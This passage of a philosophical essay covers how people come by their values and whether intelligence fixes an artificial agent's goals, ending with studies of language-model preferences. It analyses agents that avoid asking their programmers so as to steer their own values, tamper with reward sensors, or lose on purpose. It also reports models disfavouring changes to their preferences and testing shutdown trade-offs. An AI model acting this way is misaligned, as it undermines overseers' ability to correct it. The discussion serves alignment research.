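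Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect. PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018) describes a study in which 140 people answered questions about political issues and received false feedback about what they had said. Their later attitudes shifted towards the false answers. The researchers suspected that the shift would be larger if people had made up reasons for the answer, because they would then have argued themselves into it. *Depolarizing American voters* makes the more modest claim that false feedback in a US study made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

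Recent work suggests that people in choice-blindness experiments notice more swaps than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 64 people to choose between pairs of pictures on a computer and swapped their choice on 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved. With colour photographs, they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Many said they had thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported the swap.

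The evidence is weaker for faces, which most of the early studies used. Participants identified only 20 of the 68 face swaps they had not reported (29%), but this was better than guessing, since they wrongly picked out about 9% of the unswapped pairs. Their pupils widened even for the swaps they never identified, but this does not prove that they consciously noticed them. Grassi and colleagues also warn that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand.

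Social pressure seems to play a part as well. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). Some participants in the earlier studies may have noticed the swap but been too polite to say so, or doubted their own memory. Others may have changed their minds, which is easy to do when two options seem about equally good.

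These findings weaken the claim that people do not know what they have just chosen, but they leave a problem for anyone who would justify values by reflection. Someone who defends an altered answer may sincerely endorse it, and may keep endorsing it if the attitude lasts. Their endorsement then depends partly on a false belief about what they said earlier. The experimenter could correct that belief by telling them the truth, but nobody can correct every false belief people have about how they came by their values.

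The first answer was not necessarily right. The participant may have ticked a box without much thought, and the reasons they later invented for the opposite view may have been good. The experimenters measured only how far the answers moved. To find out whether the change was an improvement, someone would have to judge the arguments.

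## From inborn drives to chosen values

People sometimes revise their values on purpose, and they often describe the result as a discovery. Someone who wanted fame becomes famous and finds it dull. Someone else chases promotions for years, then decides that the ambition came from their parents and was never their own. If these are discoveries, people can have false beliefs about their own final values and correct them with evidence.

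### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values and that reward is the evidence for these beliefs. By reward they mean signals in the brain, such as enjoyment or disgust, that also reinforce behaviour. On their view, reward is distinct from a person's values, just as a thermometer reading is distinct from the temperature.

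Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. When someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, the diner pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. Another person says that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no new feeling, but the diner already believes that they value health, so their opinion of the dish rises to the extent that they trust the speaker. Finally, the diner reflects that their automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth could have caused the disgust regardless of their values, so they partly reverse the earlier downgrade.

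Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence once we learn that the sprinklers were on. Suppose the diner starts with a credence of 0.3 that they truly disvalue escamoles and a credence of 0.5 that they have a hard-wired aversion to them, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that either one is enough to cause disgust and that nothing else causes it. The probability of disgust is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65, and

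P(truly disvalues | disgust) = 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46.

If the diner then learns for certain that they have the aversion, they know they would have felt disgust whether or not they disvalued the dish. The disgust is no longer evidence, and the credence returns to 0.3. If the aversion alone caused disgust only 60% of the time, the credence would fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.42, because disgust would still be somewhat more likely if the diner truly disvalued the dish.

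This calculation assumes that a hard-wired aversion is not one of the diner's values, and one reader of the essay asked how anyone could know that. If the diner counted it as a value, learning of it would raise the credence to 1. Another reader described a sadist who enjoys hurting people but does not want to hurt them. The authors replied that the sadist can attribute the enjoyment to a hard-wired response and so become less confident that they value other people's pain. But a sadist who regarded pity as the hard-wired response could explain away the pity instead. Reward can count for or against a value only after a person has decided which feelings express their values and which interfere with them.

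### Whether there is anything to discover

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain and AI safety, found it strange to say that people discover their values. He objected that "learning about" something implies that one's beliefs converge on a fact, and he doubts that people's desires converge on anything. Someone who expects a dish to be excellent and is disappointed has learned something about the dish. But a teenager who gives up an ideal has matured, as wine does in a barrel, rather than discovered what they valued all along.

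A sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), replies with the example of a television showing a strange object that exists only as computer graphics. A viewer can still notice a scratch on the object, predict that a shiny spot will be there later, and be wrong about the object's shape. The object counts as a thing because "one object, seen from many angles" is a much shorter description of the pictures than a list of every dot on the screen. In the same way, the paper argues, a person's values are whatever consistent set of valuations gives a short description of that person's rewards. The paper accepts that this is an empirical claim. If rewards cannot be summarised this way, people who think they are learning about their values are not learning about anything.

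The comparison also provides a test for whether a value has changed. Ageing and pregnancy alter what people find rewarding for years at a time, so the shortest description of their rewards includes one set of values before the change and another after it. By contrast, someone who thinks they value power may feel unexpectedly squeamish when they have to hurt others to get it. If they would always have felt this way, their values have stayed the same and only their beliefs about those values have changed.

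However, a short description of an agent's rewards may not match anything the agent cares about. One reader suggested that the rats that suddenly approached the cue for salt had valued a healthy salt balance all along. By the authors' test, this is correct if it summarises the rats' rewards better than saying that they disliked salt and later liked it, even if the rats did not know that salt would help them. The summary may then describe what evolution achieved rather than what the rats were trying to do.

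The paper compares a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue. The viewer concludes that the television is faulty, and the drug user should likewise conclude that the drug is distorting the signal. Byrnes replied that some users say the drug is wonderful and that they value it. He thinks people regard the rush as an intrusion when they are already repelled by the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. Another reader considered someone who loves singing except when ill. This could mean that illness distorts the signal, or that the person values singing only while healthy. Since the signal doesn't show a real object, nothing seems to make either description correct.

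The reply was that useful quantities often have some uncertainty that no data can remove. Someone who treated a gas's temperature as a hidden cause of its particles' speeds could know every speed and still be very slightly unsure of the temperature. When two people have the same rewards but disagree about what they value, they differ in their priors, which are presumably built into their bodies. This answer is consistent, but the uncertainty about temperature is tiny, whereas the two views of a drug recommend opposite actions. And if built-in priors decide between those views, evidence about one's values depends on the kind of starting point it seemed to replace.

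### What reward does for the is-ought gap

Even when reward is good evidence, the diner learns "I value this food", which is a fact about the diner. Such facts do not entail that anyone ought to pursue what they value. A sadist might be certain, on excellent evidence, that he values cruelty and still ask whether he ought to be cruel. We could define "ought" so that people ought to do whatever satisfies their values, but the step from "is" to "ought" would then depend on that definition, and reward would supply only a factual premise.

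Wentworth discusses a case like this in the comments on a later essay, *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). The essay roughly equates a person's values with what they yearn for when they imagine it, and goodness with the messages people spread about what others should value. Wei Dai asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents and society have taught him that it is wrong. The essay seemed to imply that he should torture as many animals as he can without losing other people's cooperation. Wentworth mentioned practical reasons against this, such as keeping one's friends, but accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. He added that everyone has to decide at some point what counts as evidence about value, and that he would be very wary of counting social messages.

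Dai could decide the opposite and treat what his parents taught him as evidence too. Each would then update correctly by his own standards, like two agents that share all their observations but disagree about which ones would be more likely if a value were true.

The proposal does explain how a Humean agent could be unsure what to want. If the agent already wants whatever its values recommend, a new belief about those values will change what it does, just as the water test changed what the thirsty agent wanted to drink.

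### Rational relations between values

When the diner heard that escamoles were healthy, a belief about one value changed their view of another. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that most human values are connected in this way. For example, he is confident that the cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met this cousin or seen anyone there react to a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. On his account, values look like a jumble only if we list them without asking why people hold them.

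He proposes a formula for how much an agent values an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. Rearranged, it is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(xᵢ) − V(not xᵢ)] × [P(xᵢ | o) − P(xᵢ | not o)],

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. The probabilities should reflect what would happen if something brought o about, since people who choose a vaccine may already be at unusual risk. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 10% to 4%. If she cares nothing for vaccination in itself, she values it at 50 × 0.06 = 3. If she learned that she was already immune, its value would drop to 0.

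An observer can use the same reasoning in reverse. If Miriam gets the vaccine, the observer can infer that she wants to avoid flu and predict that she will also want to avoid a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx says that an ordinary utility function can represent that she values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. A machine that concluded that she found vaccination itself rewarding would misunderstand her and predict her choices poorly in new situations.

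These relations are rational in the sense that Miriam would be making a mistake if she kept valuing the vaccine after learning that it did nothing. But they are instrumental, and the formula takes r as given. If Miriam rated having flu at +50, the formula would give the vaccine a value of −3. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but if asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. So the rational structure of values may explain most of what people want, but not the few values that the rest depend on.

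### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt's account of second-order desires suggests another way to assess a value, by whether the agent wants to be moved by it. In a 1971 paper, he described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. When someone does want a desire to move him to act, Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, while a willing addict is glad to act on the same craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

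On this account, a desire is fully a person's own when the person identifies with it. But a second-order desire is still a desire, and the philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should count as the person's own any more than the craving does. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too. Frankfurt originally answered that a person can end the series by committing to a desire decisively. He later said that it is enough to be satisfied with the desire, meaning that the person has no wish to change how things stand. Either answer explains how the series stops, but neither shows that the desire is justified, since a fanatic can be as decisive and as satisfied as anyone else.

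Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, explains the same conflict without giving either level authority. In his model, the brain gives every thought a positive or negative charge, called its valence, and people tend to act on plans with positive valence. A smoker who wants to quit finds smoking attractive when thinking about the taste of a cigarette, but unattractive when thinking about being a person who smokes. What the smoker does depends partly on which thought is in mind at the time and how strong its valence is.

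Byrnes also gives a reason to distrust what people say they endorse. When a smoker announces that they are going to quit, their immediate thought is about the announcement. How they will look to themselves and to others is vivid, while the effort of quitting is distant. So even sincere statements about values tend to favour what people like to see in themselves. The wish to quit therefore has its own causes, which need not make it wiser than the craving, though this does not show that the craving is the smoker's real value.

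### When present values choose later ones

An agent that can influence its future values may try to bias them towards its current ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with an artificial agent that has a credence of 0.5 that it should produce cakes and 0.5 that it should produce deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and it will believe their answer.

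Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, divided values. If it asks, it will end up either baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. Since it gives each kind of product half weight, it expects

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It prefers not to ask because it mistakenly judges its future actions by values it will have given up by then. If it instead judges each result by the values it will have at the time, asking is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2, so it asks.

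This correction is not enough if the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's credences stay at 0.5 until someone tells it the answer. The agent therefore avoids asking, much as a manager might avoid asking whether a profitable practice is legal.

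Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every action a and every utility function u,

the expected later credence that u is correct, given a = the present credence that u is correct.

An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must already be certain of cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Similarly, when an agent updates its factual beliefs by conditionalisation, the probability it expects to have after looking at some evidence, averaged over what it might see, equals its current probability.

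An agent that follows the rule may still avoid learning about its values. Suppose it can make three of one product but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing more about its values, its expected utility is 1.5. If a reliable source will tell it that the right product is the harder one to make, its expected utility is only 1, so it will avoid the source. Yet its credences in cake and death stay at 0.5 on average, as the rule requires. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it holds conditional on every fact, including facts about which product is easier to make. An agent that obeys the stronger rule never gives up expected utility to avoid learning about its values. I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence is worth having does not guarantee this by itself, because it assumes that the evidence does not change the utility function.

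Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use a more familiar example. A child will become either a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to be, and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 to someone with that goal, and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 to someone with the other. What the child is doing depends on what the parents would say:

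| What the parents would say | What asking does |
|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | It reveals an answer that the child cannot affect |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It lets the child pick a goal by picking a parent |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | Neither parent is a better bet, but the choice of parent can still change the goal |

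In the last row, a quarter of the possible families have a mother who would say "banker" and a father who would say "doctor". No fact about such a family makes either career the right one, because the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that acquiring values resembles Bayesian learning only when the agent's own actions cannot influence what it will learn. Otherwise the agent can exploit the process even if it cannot shift the odds. In their chess example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. If it can arrange beforehand to want the other side to win, it is still equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, but its goal is easier to achieve because it can lose on purpose.

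Treating reward as evidence runs into the same difficulty. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the idea, in which an agent uses reward to infer an unknown true utility function. Suppose the agent thinks a state is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so it expects a reward of 0.5 there. If it tampers with its sensor so that the reading is always 1, and then takes the reading at face value, it will become certain that the state is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent makes exactly the same choices as one that just maximises reward, including the choice to tamper. To prevent this, they allow only actions for which the agent's forecast of its reward agrees with its beliefs about the utility function. This rules out tampering, because the agent would forecast a reward of 1 with certainty while believing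 there is only a 50% chance that the state is worth 1.

Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as an idealised version of their own model and say that we can avoid such tampering because we have beliefs about our values. The proof suggests that those beliefs help only if a person also knows which rewards to discount, such as the drug rush.

Armstrong considers another design that removes the agent's motive to steer changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, the design adds a constant to its utility so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose by the change. The agent fully pursues u until the switch and v afterwards. But before the switch, it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain in u. It is also indifferent to which v it moves to, so its indifference gives it no reason to think that the new values are better.

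### What an idealised self would want

De Font-Reaulx ends by asking whether a machine should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. Many people would say the machine should do what he would want if he knew more. Some philosophers base a theory of value on this idea, holding that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. The theory allows that people can be wrong about what to value without assuming that value exists apart from what anyone wants.

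The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds this view attractive, argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and no neutral way to choose among them. Some cases are easy. If a man wants his puppy to be happy but the puppy is really an unfeeling robot, better information will change his mind, and we can call his original wish a mistake about means. But most people's values conflict, so the theory also has to turn a confused set of wishes into a consistent one. We can't check whether the procedure gives correct results, because its results are supposed to define what is valuable for the person.

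The most natural proposal, giving the person full information, would produce a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light and cannot explain why to his present self. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, and it is unclear which of the two is mistaken. An ant with full information would be stranger still, and few people would ask it how to treat ants. The order in which someone learns things may also affect which values they end up with. And if facts alone cannot settle a conflict between final values, full information cannot either.

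We might instead let people's actual preferences choose the procedure, such as careful thought in a calm mood. But people have conflicting preferences about how to reflect as well as about what to want, and a preference about reflection does not obviously have more authority than the values it would overrule. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who endorses reading widely, but learns what this novel would do, has a reason not to read it. If they read it anyway and became an egoist, they would be glad they had read it.

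Letting the idealised self choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because we would first need to know which idealised self to ask. Many procedures would produce selves who approve of the procedure that made them, just as a brainwashed person may be grateful for the change.

Carlsmith's possible idealised selves might still agree on some answers. He doubts that many of them would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he could still be wrong to do so. One reader warned of a risk in deferring to reflection at all. People with few firm convictions have little to lose by it, but those who already care deeply about something could end up trading it for an outcome that depended on which book they read first.

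Demski (2025), in *Legitimate Deliberation*, tries to distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, roughly, that people who know what they will believe later should believe it now. Demski objects that nobody should defer to their drunk or dreaming self, or to what they will remember in a year about what they ate yesterday. He argues that we should defer only to future opinions that we will have reached legitimately. He lists dozens of marks of legitimate reasoning, such as valid logic, credible assumptions, and the absence of an agenda, and suspects that no short definition covers them all.

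A reader answered that people also have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which lead to different conclusions. We can check a drunk driver's judgment of distance by measuring, but we can't check final values that way. We can ask whether someone lied to the altruist or kept her from sleeping, but if nobody did, her friends may still disagree about whether the novel enlightened or corrupted her.

### Whether a choice adds anything

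Byrnes thinks that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as those that make pain bad, food good when we're hungry, and admiration welcome. He distinguishes these drives from goals like getting out of debt, which can't be innate because nobody is born with a concept of debt. People acquire concepts, and a thought becomes attractive to them when it regularly leads to another thought that already is. He describes a 12-year-old girl who loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because the older teenagers she admires wear them. She may have begun by wanting to be like them, but she now loves the clothes themselves and would be insulted to hear that she was copying. Wentworth agreed that such a taste becomes one of her values once the clothes themselves appeal to her, and not only because she fears being disliked.

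A value can therefore have content that no inborn drive contained, but drives and information together might still determine what a person comes to value. Byrnes doubts that they do, because people can change the standards they reflect by as they reflect. Two people might have the same drives and knowledge, and both favour their own town and like to be consistent. One thinks about consistency first, comes to prize it, and decides that people elsewhere matter just as much. The other thinks about loyalty first and decides that a demand for perfect consistency is cold. Each then judges later questions by the new standard, and their values may never converge. The difference comes from the order of their thoughts, which is neither a drive nor information about what matters. Byrnes adds that real people also differ in how strongly they feel each drive, so he expects their values to differ even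 after a great deal of thought.

*The Primacy of the Passions* holds that we don't perceive value as we perceive the world around us. Instead, reflection constitutes value by giving order and structure to our desires. In particular cases we usually want things because they are valuable, but on the whole they are valuable because we, at our best, desire them. On this view, a chosen value is more than a raw impulse, as a building is more than a heap of bricks. But the view depends on what "at our best" means. If the phrase already includes a standard for good desires, someone can ask where that standard came from. If it doesn't, two people who have ordered their desires differently can both be at their best.

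Carlsmith's own conclusion is closer to existentialism. He thinks a person's values may not yet exist in enough detail for reflection to uncover them, so at some point the person has to create them by choosing. He admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice would differ from picking at random, although he expects there is an explanation. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self. But if the friend refuses because he hates cruelty, he is relying on a value he already has, and without any such value he has no more reason to refuse than to accept.

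## Whether greater intelligence fixes an artificial agent's goals

If reason led every mind to good values, a machine that became intelligent enough would correct any mistakes its designers had made about what it should want. But the machine could become far more capable and keep pursuing the mistaken goals if reason leaves final values open. People who study artificial agents mostly debate this through the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

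### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The usual example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's version of the claim, asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why someone asks. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore answer it just as well.

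The weak form of Yudkowsky's thesis is only that, for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be more complicated, less efficient or worse at reflecting on itself than the difficulty of the goal requires. Both forms exclude impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and both allow for designs that can pursue only certain goals, such as a signal from the machine's own sensors.

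Neither form of the thesis shows which goals a trained machine is likely to have. An outcome can be possible but very unlikely, like tossing a hundred heads in a row. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then reasoning as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice.

The weak form's only premise about motivation is that some possible mind could know what is right without being moved by it. This contradicts the view that moral knowledge necessarily motivates every mind that has it. But it does not rule out moral facts, or require the Humean theory to be true of human beings, who might have "besires" (single states that are both beliefs and desires) even if a machine did not. The paperclip maximiser in Arbital's example has no opinion about the value of human life, because it only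 calculates how many paperclips each action would produce. Someone who thinks, as Smith does, that some reasons bind agents regardless of what those agents want can accept that this machine is possible and still call it irrational.

The strong form needs two more premises, that an agent can do science just as well when it wants knowledge only as a means, and that a goal can survive the agent's own reflection without extra difficulty. Yudkowsky supports the second premise with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that people would then die. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become benevolent because it would then make fewer paperclips.

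One objection is that the argument from the variety of possible minds proves too much, since it would equally show that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts this criticism of the argument from variety but holds that the other arguments have no parallel in arithmetic. False arithmetic would make a mind worse at building things, whereas wanting paperclips would not. An agent that wrongly believes the sky is green usually has some reason to check, whatever it wants, but a paperclip maximiser has no reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips.

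Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He suggested that only some goals may stay stable in a powerful system that keeps retraining itself, such as goals defined directly by what the system senses. He thought human values were much less likely to stay stable than a goal of making paperclips. If he is right, the thesis is false, but in a way that makes intelligence less likely to make machines benevolent.

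### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor rejected the strong form and proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change agents' values but does not make them converge completely. In her view, an agent's mind does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought leaves unchanged.

She reads the strong form as implying that an agent's program is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a program for its goal. But a goal can reuse concepts already in the rest of the program, which makes the whole program shorter, and Solomonoff's prior assigns higher probability to shorter programs. So even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some are more natural than others.

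One of her arguments starts from the limits of computing power. No real agent can follow the rules of Bayesian decision theory exactly in a complicated world. Taylor expects unintelligent agents to have beliefs and preferences that fit no coherent utility function, and intelligent ones to come closer to having one, partly because money pumps punish inconsistency. Intelligence would then affect values. It could change their content as well as their form, although a money pump does not determine which preference an agent should give up. One reader replied that the weak form survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to reach any coherent utility function that fits an accurate picture of the world by some path of learning. (Taylor also appeals to the fact that the same choices fit many pairs of credences and utilities, but she considers that argument weaker.)

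Another argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market among a growing number of programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The method can end up with many different probabilities for these statements, so they resemble values in not converging on one answer. But the probabilities still change as the method finds connections with other statements. If a designer wrote the agent's utilities into the theory as statements, the agent would revise its view of what was valuable as it reasoned.

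A reader objected that the strong form already allows for this, because if the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable statement, that is part of the goal's difficulty. A designer could also keep the utilities out of the theory, store them as a fixed function, and use logical induction only for facts. Taylor thinks such simple divisions tend to fail when a system has enough computing power, because its search for good programs may find one that has its own goals and takes over. Another reader was confident that an agent could defend itself against such programs. I don't think logical induction settles the question, because in the example values change only when someone has represented them as uncertain statements.

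I find her argument from changes of ontology the most convincing. An agent's goal refers to things in its ontology, which is its theory of what exists, and a better theory may not contain them in the same form. Suppose a machine that knows only Newton's physics wants there to be as much mass as possible, and then learns about relativity. If it accelerates a 1 kg ball to 60% of the speed of light, the ball's rest mass is still 1 kg, but its "relativistic mass", which includes the energy of its motion, is 1.25 kg. Newton's physics has only one kind of mass, so the old goal does not determine whether the machine should build accelerators.

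The machine could choose whichever interpretation distorts its old picture least. Taylor answers that any measure of distortion would look more like a preference than a requirement of reason. A reader replied that there may be a general method for carrying values from one picture to another, and that the failure of attempts so far is weak evidence that none exists. Even without such a method, the weak form could still be true, since one possible agent might keep counting rest mass and another relativistic mass. The strong form is harder to defend, because Gandhi's test requires an agent to know how its present goal applies to the future it is judging.

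Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, where ninety degrees would mean they are orthogonal and zero would mean they converge completely. One reader suggested sixty degrees. Taylor admits that it's unclear what her number measures.

### Whether a clever enough machine would see the point

Some moral realists hope for more convergence than Taylor expects. They argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to understand calculus and know that there can be no married bachelors. If it can discover facts like these, which aren't learned by observation, it should also discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, but in practice we would expect that person's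 general ability to reason to correct their mistakes about evolution.

This argument needs three premises: that there are moral facts, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that finding them changes what an agent wants. Someone might give these credences of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Their credence that the argument works would be 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.36, even though they find every premise likely. One defender of the argument is about 85% confident in moral realism but about 50% confident that the orthogonality thesis is false.

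Defenders of the view that greater intelligence fixes an agent's goals often cite Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and say that a fully rational machine would never be like him. But if Parfit's man is irrational, it is not because he lacks information or intelligence. A realist critic used this case to distinguish two kinds of rationality. An agent is procedurally rational if it weighs evidence and avoids incoherence, and substantively rational if it responds correctly to the reasons there are. More intelligence may bring only the procedural kind. The critic compared possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many dense clusters, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning takes a thinker from wherever it starts towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks which cluster is true.

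The realist replied that reflection lets people grasp new truths as well as tidy up old opinions. The comparison with mathematics does not show this, though it may be true. A machine with bad calculus can notice its error whatever it wants, because its bridges will fall down. A mistake about the value of paperclips would not show up this way, because the machine would still have as many paperclips as it expected.

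### Which goals would survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, argues that agents' goals would converge, without relying on moral facts. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not make them kind, but argues that some agents would outlast others if many competed and improved themselves. An agent devoted to paperclips must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improves, and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Agents that only want more intelligence and more options have neither problem. The essay concludes that if competition favours any final goal, it favours intelligence itself.

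Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two groups of agents start out equally numerous, but pursuing paperclips makes one group's growth factor 1% smaller than the other's in each generation. After 100 generations the rivals would outnumber the paperclip agents by about 2.7 to 1, and after 1,000 by about 23,000 to 1. But if the paperclip agents eliminated their rivals in the tenth generation, the disadvantage would no longer make them lose. The essay calls this the strongest objection and answers that a sole ruler would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and foresee threats. That gives the ruler a reason to value intelligence as a means, which a paperclip maximiser would do anyway.

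Critics also doubted that the essay addressed the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. They accepted that competition favours some goals over others. The essay argues that it would be odd for an agent clever enough to conquer the world never to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A critic answered that the agent could notice and not care, just as people know that evolution shaped their values and keep them anyway. Another reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants do not compete with us for control of the future.

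The essay lists observations that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets as their understanding of the world changed. Nobody has yet watched a self-improving machine long enough to check. Even if the essay were right, it would show only which values prevail, and Street's argument about evolution gives a reason not to assume that those are the values worth having.

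### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers can study which preferences existing training methods produce. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

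They summarised the answers by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together predict how often the model will choose it over another outcome y:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The more accurately such numbers predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

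More capable models, as measured by scores on a broad test of knowledge, had more coherent preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility and had preferences more similar to one another's. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi would predict, but choosing between descriptions is very different from resisting a change.

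To check whether superficial changes affected the results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little. Some models answered "A" whichever outcome came first. The researchers interpreted this as indifference and averaged over both orders to get a preference of 50%. A model might also answer this way because it cannot compare the outcomes, or because the answer depends on details it does not have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore also lets models answer "equal preference" or "depends".

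### Tests that change more than the wording

Later studies mostly agree that rewording alone has a small effect, but they found models less stable under more substantial changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which studied how models compare countries, found that paraphrasing a question produced significant shifts in 10% of its tests, while changing the deployment context, the setting in which the model was supposedly working, did so in 37%. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds as losses instead of gains changed how risky the models' advice was. The average shift was 0.363 on the study's scale, both for the original questions and for conversational paraphrases of them.

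In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) asked eight models to make trade-offs involving their own deletion, shutdown or leisure time. Of the 48 model-topic combinations, only five showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

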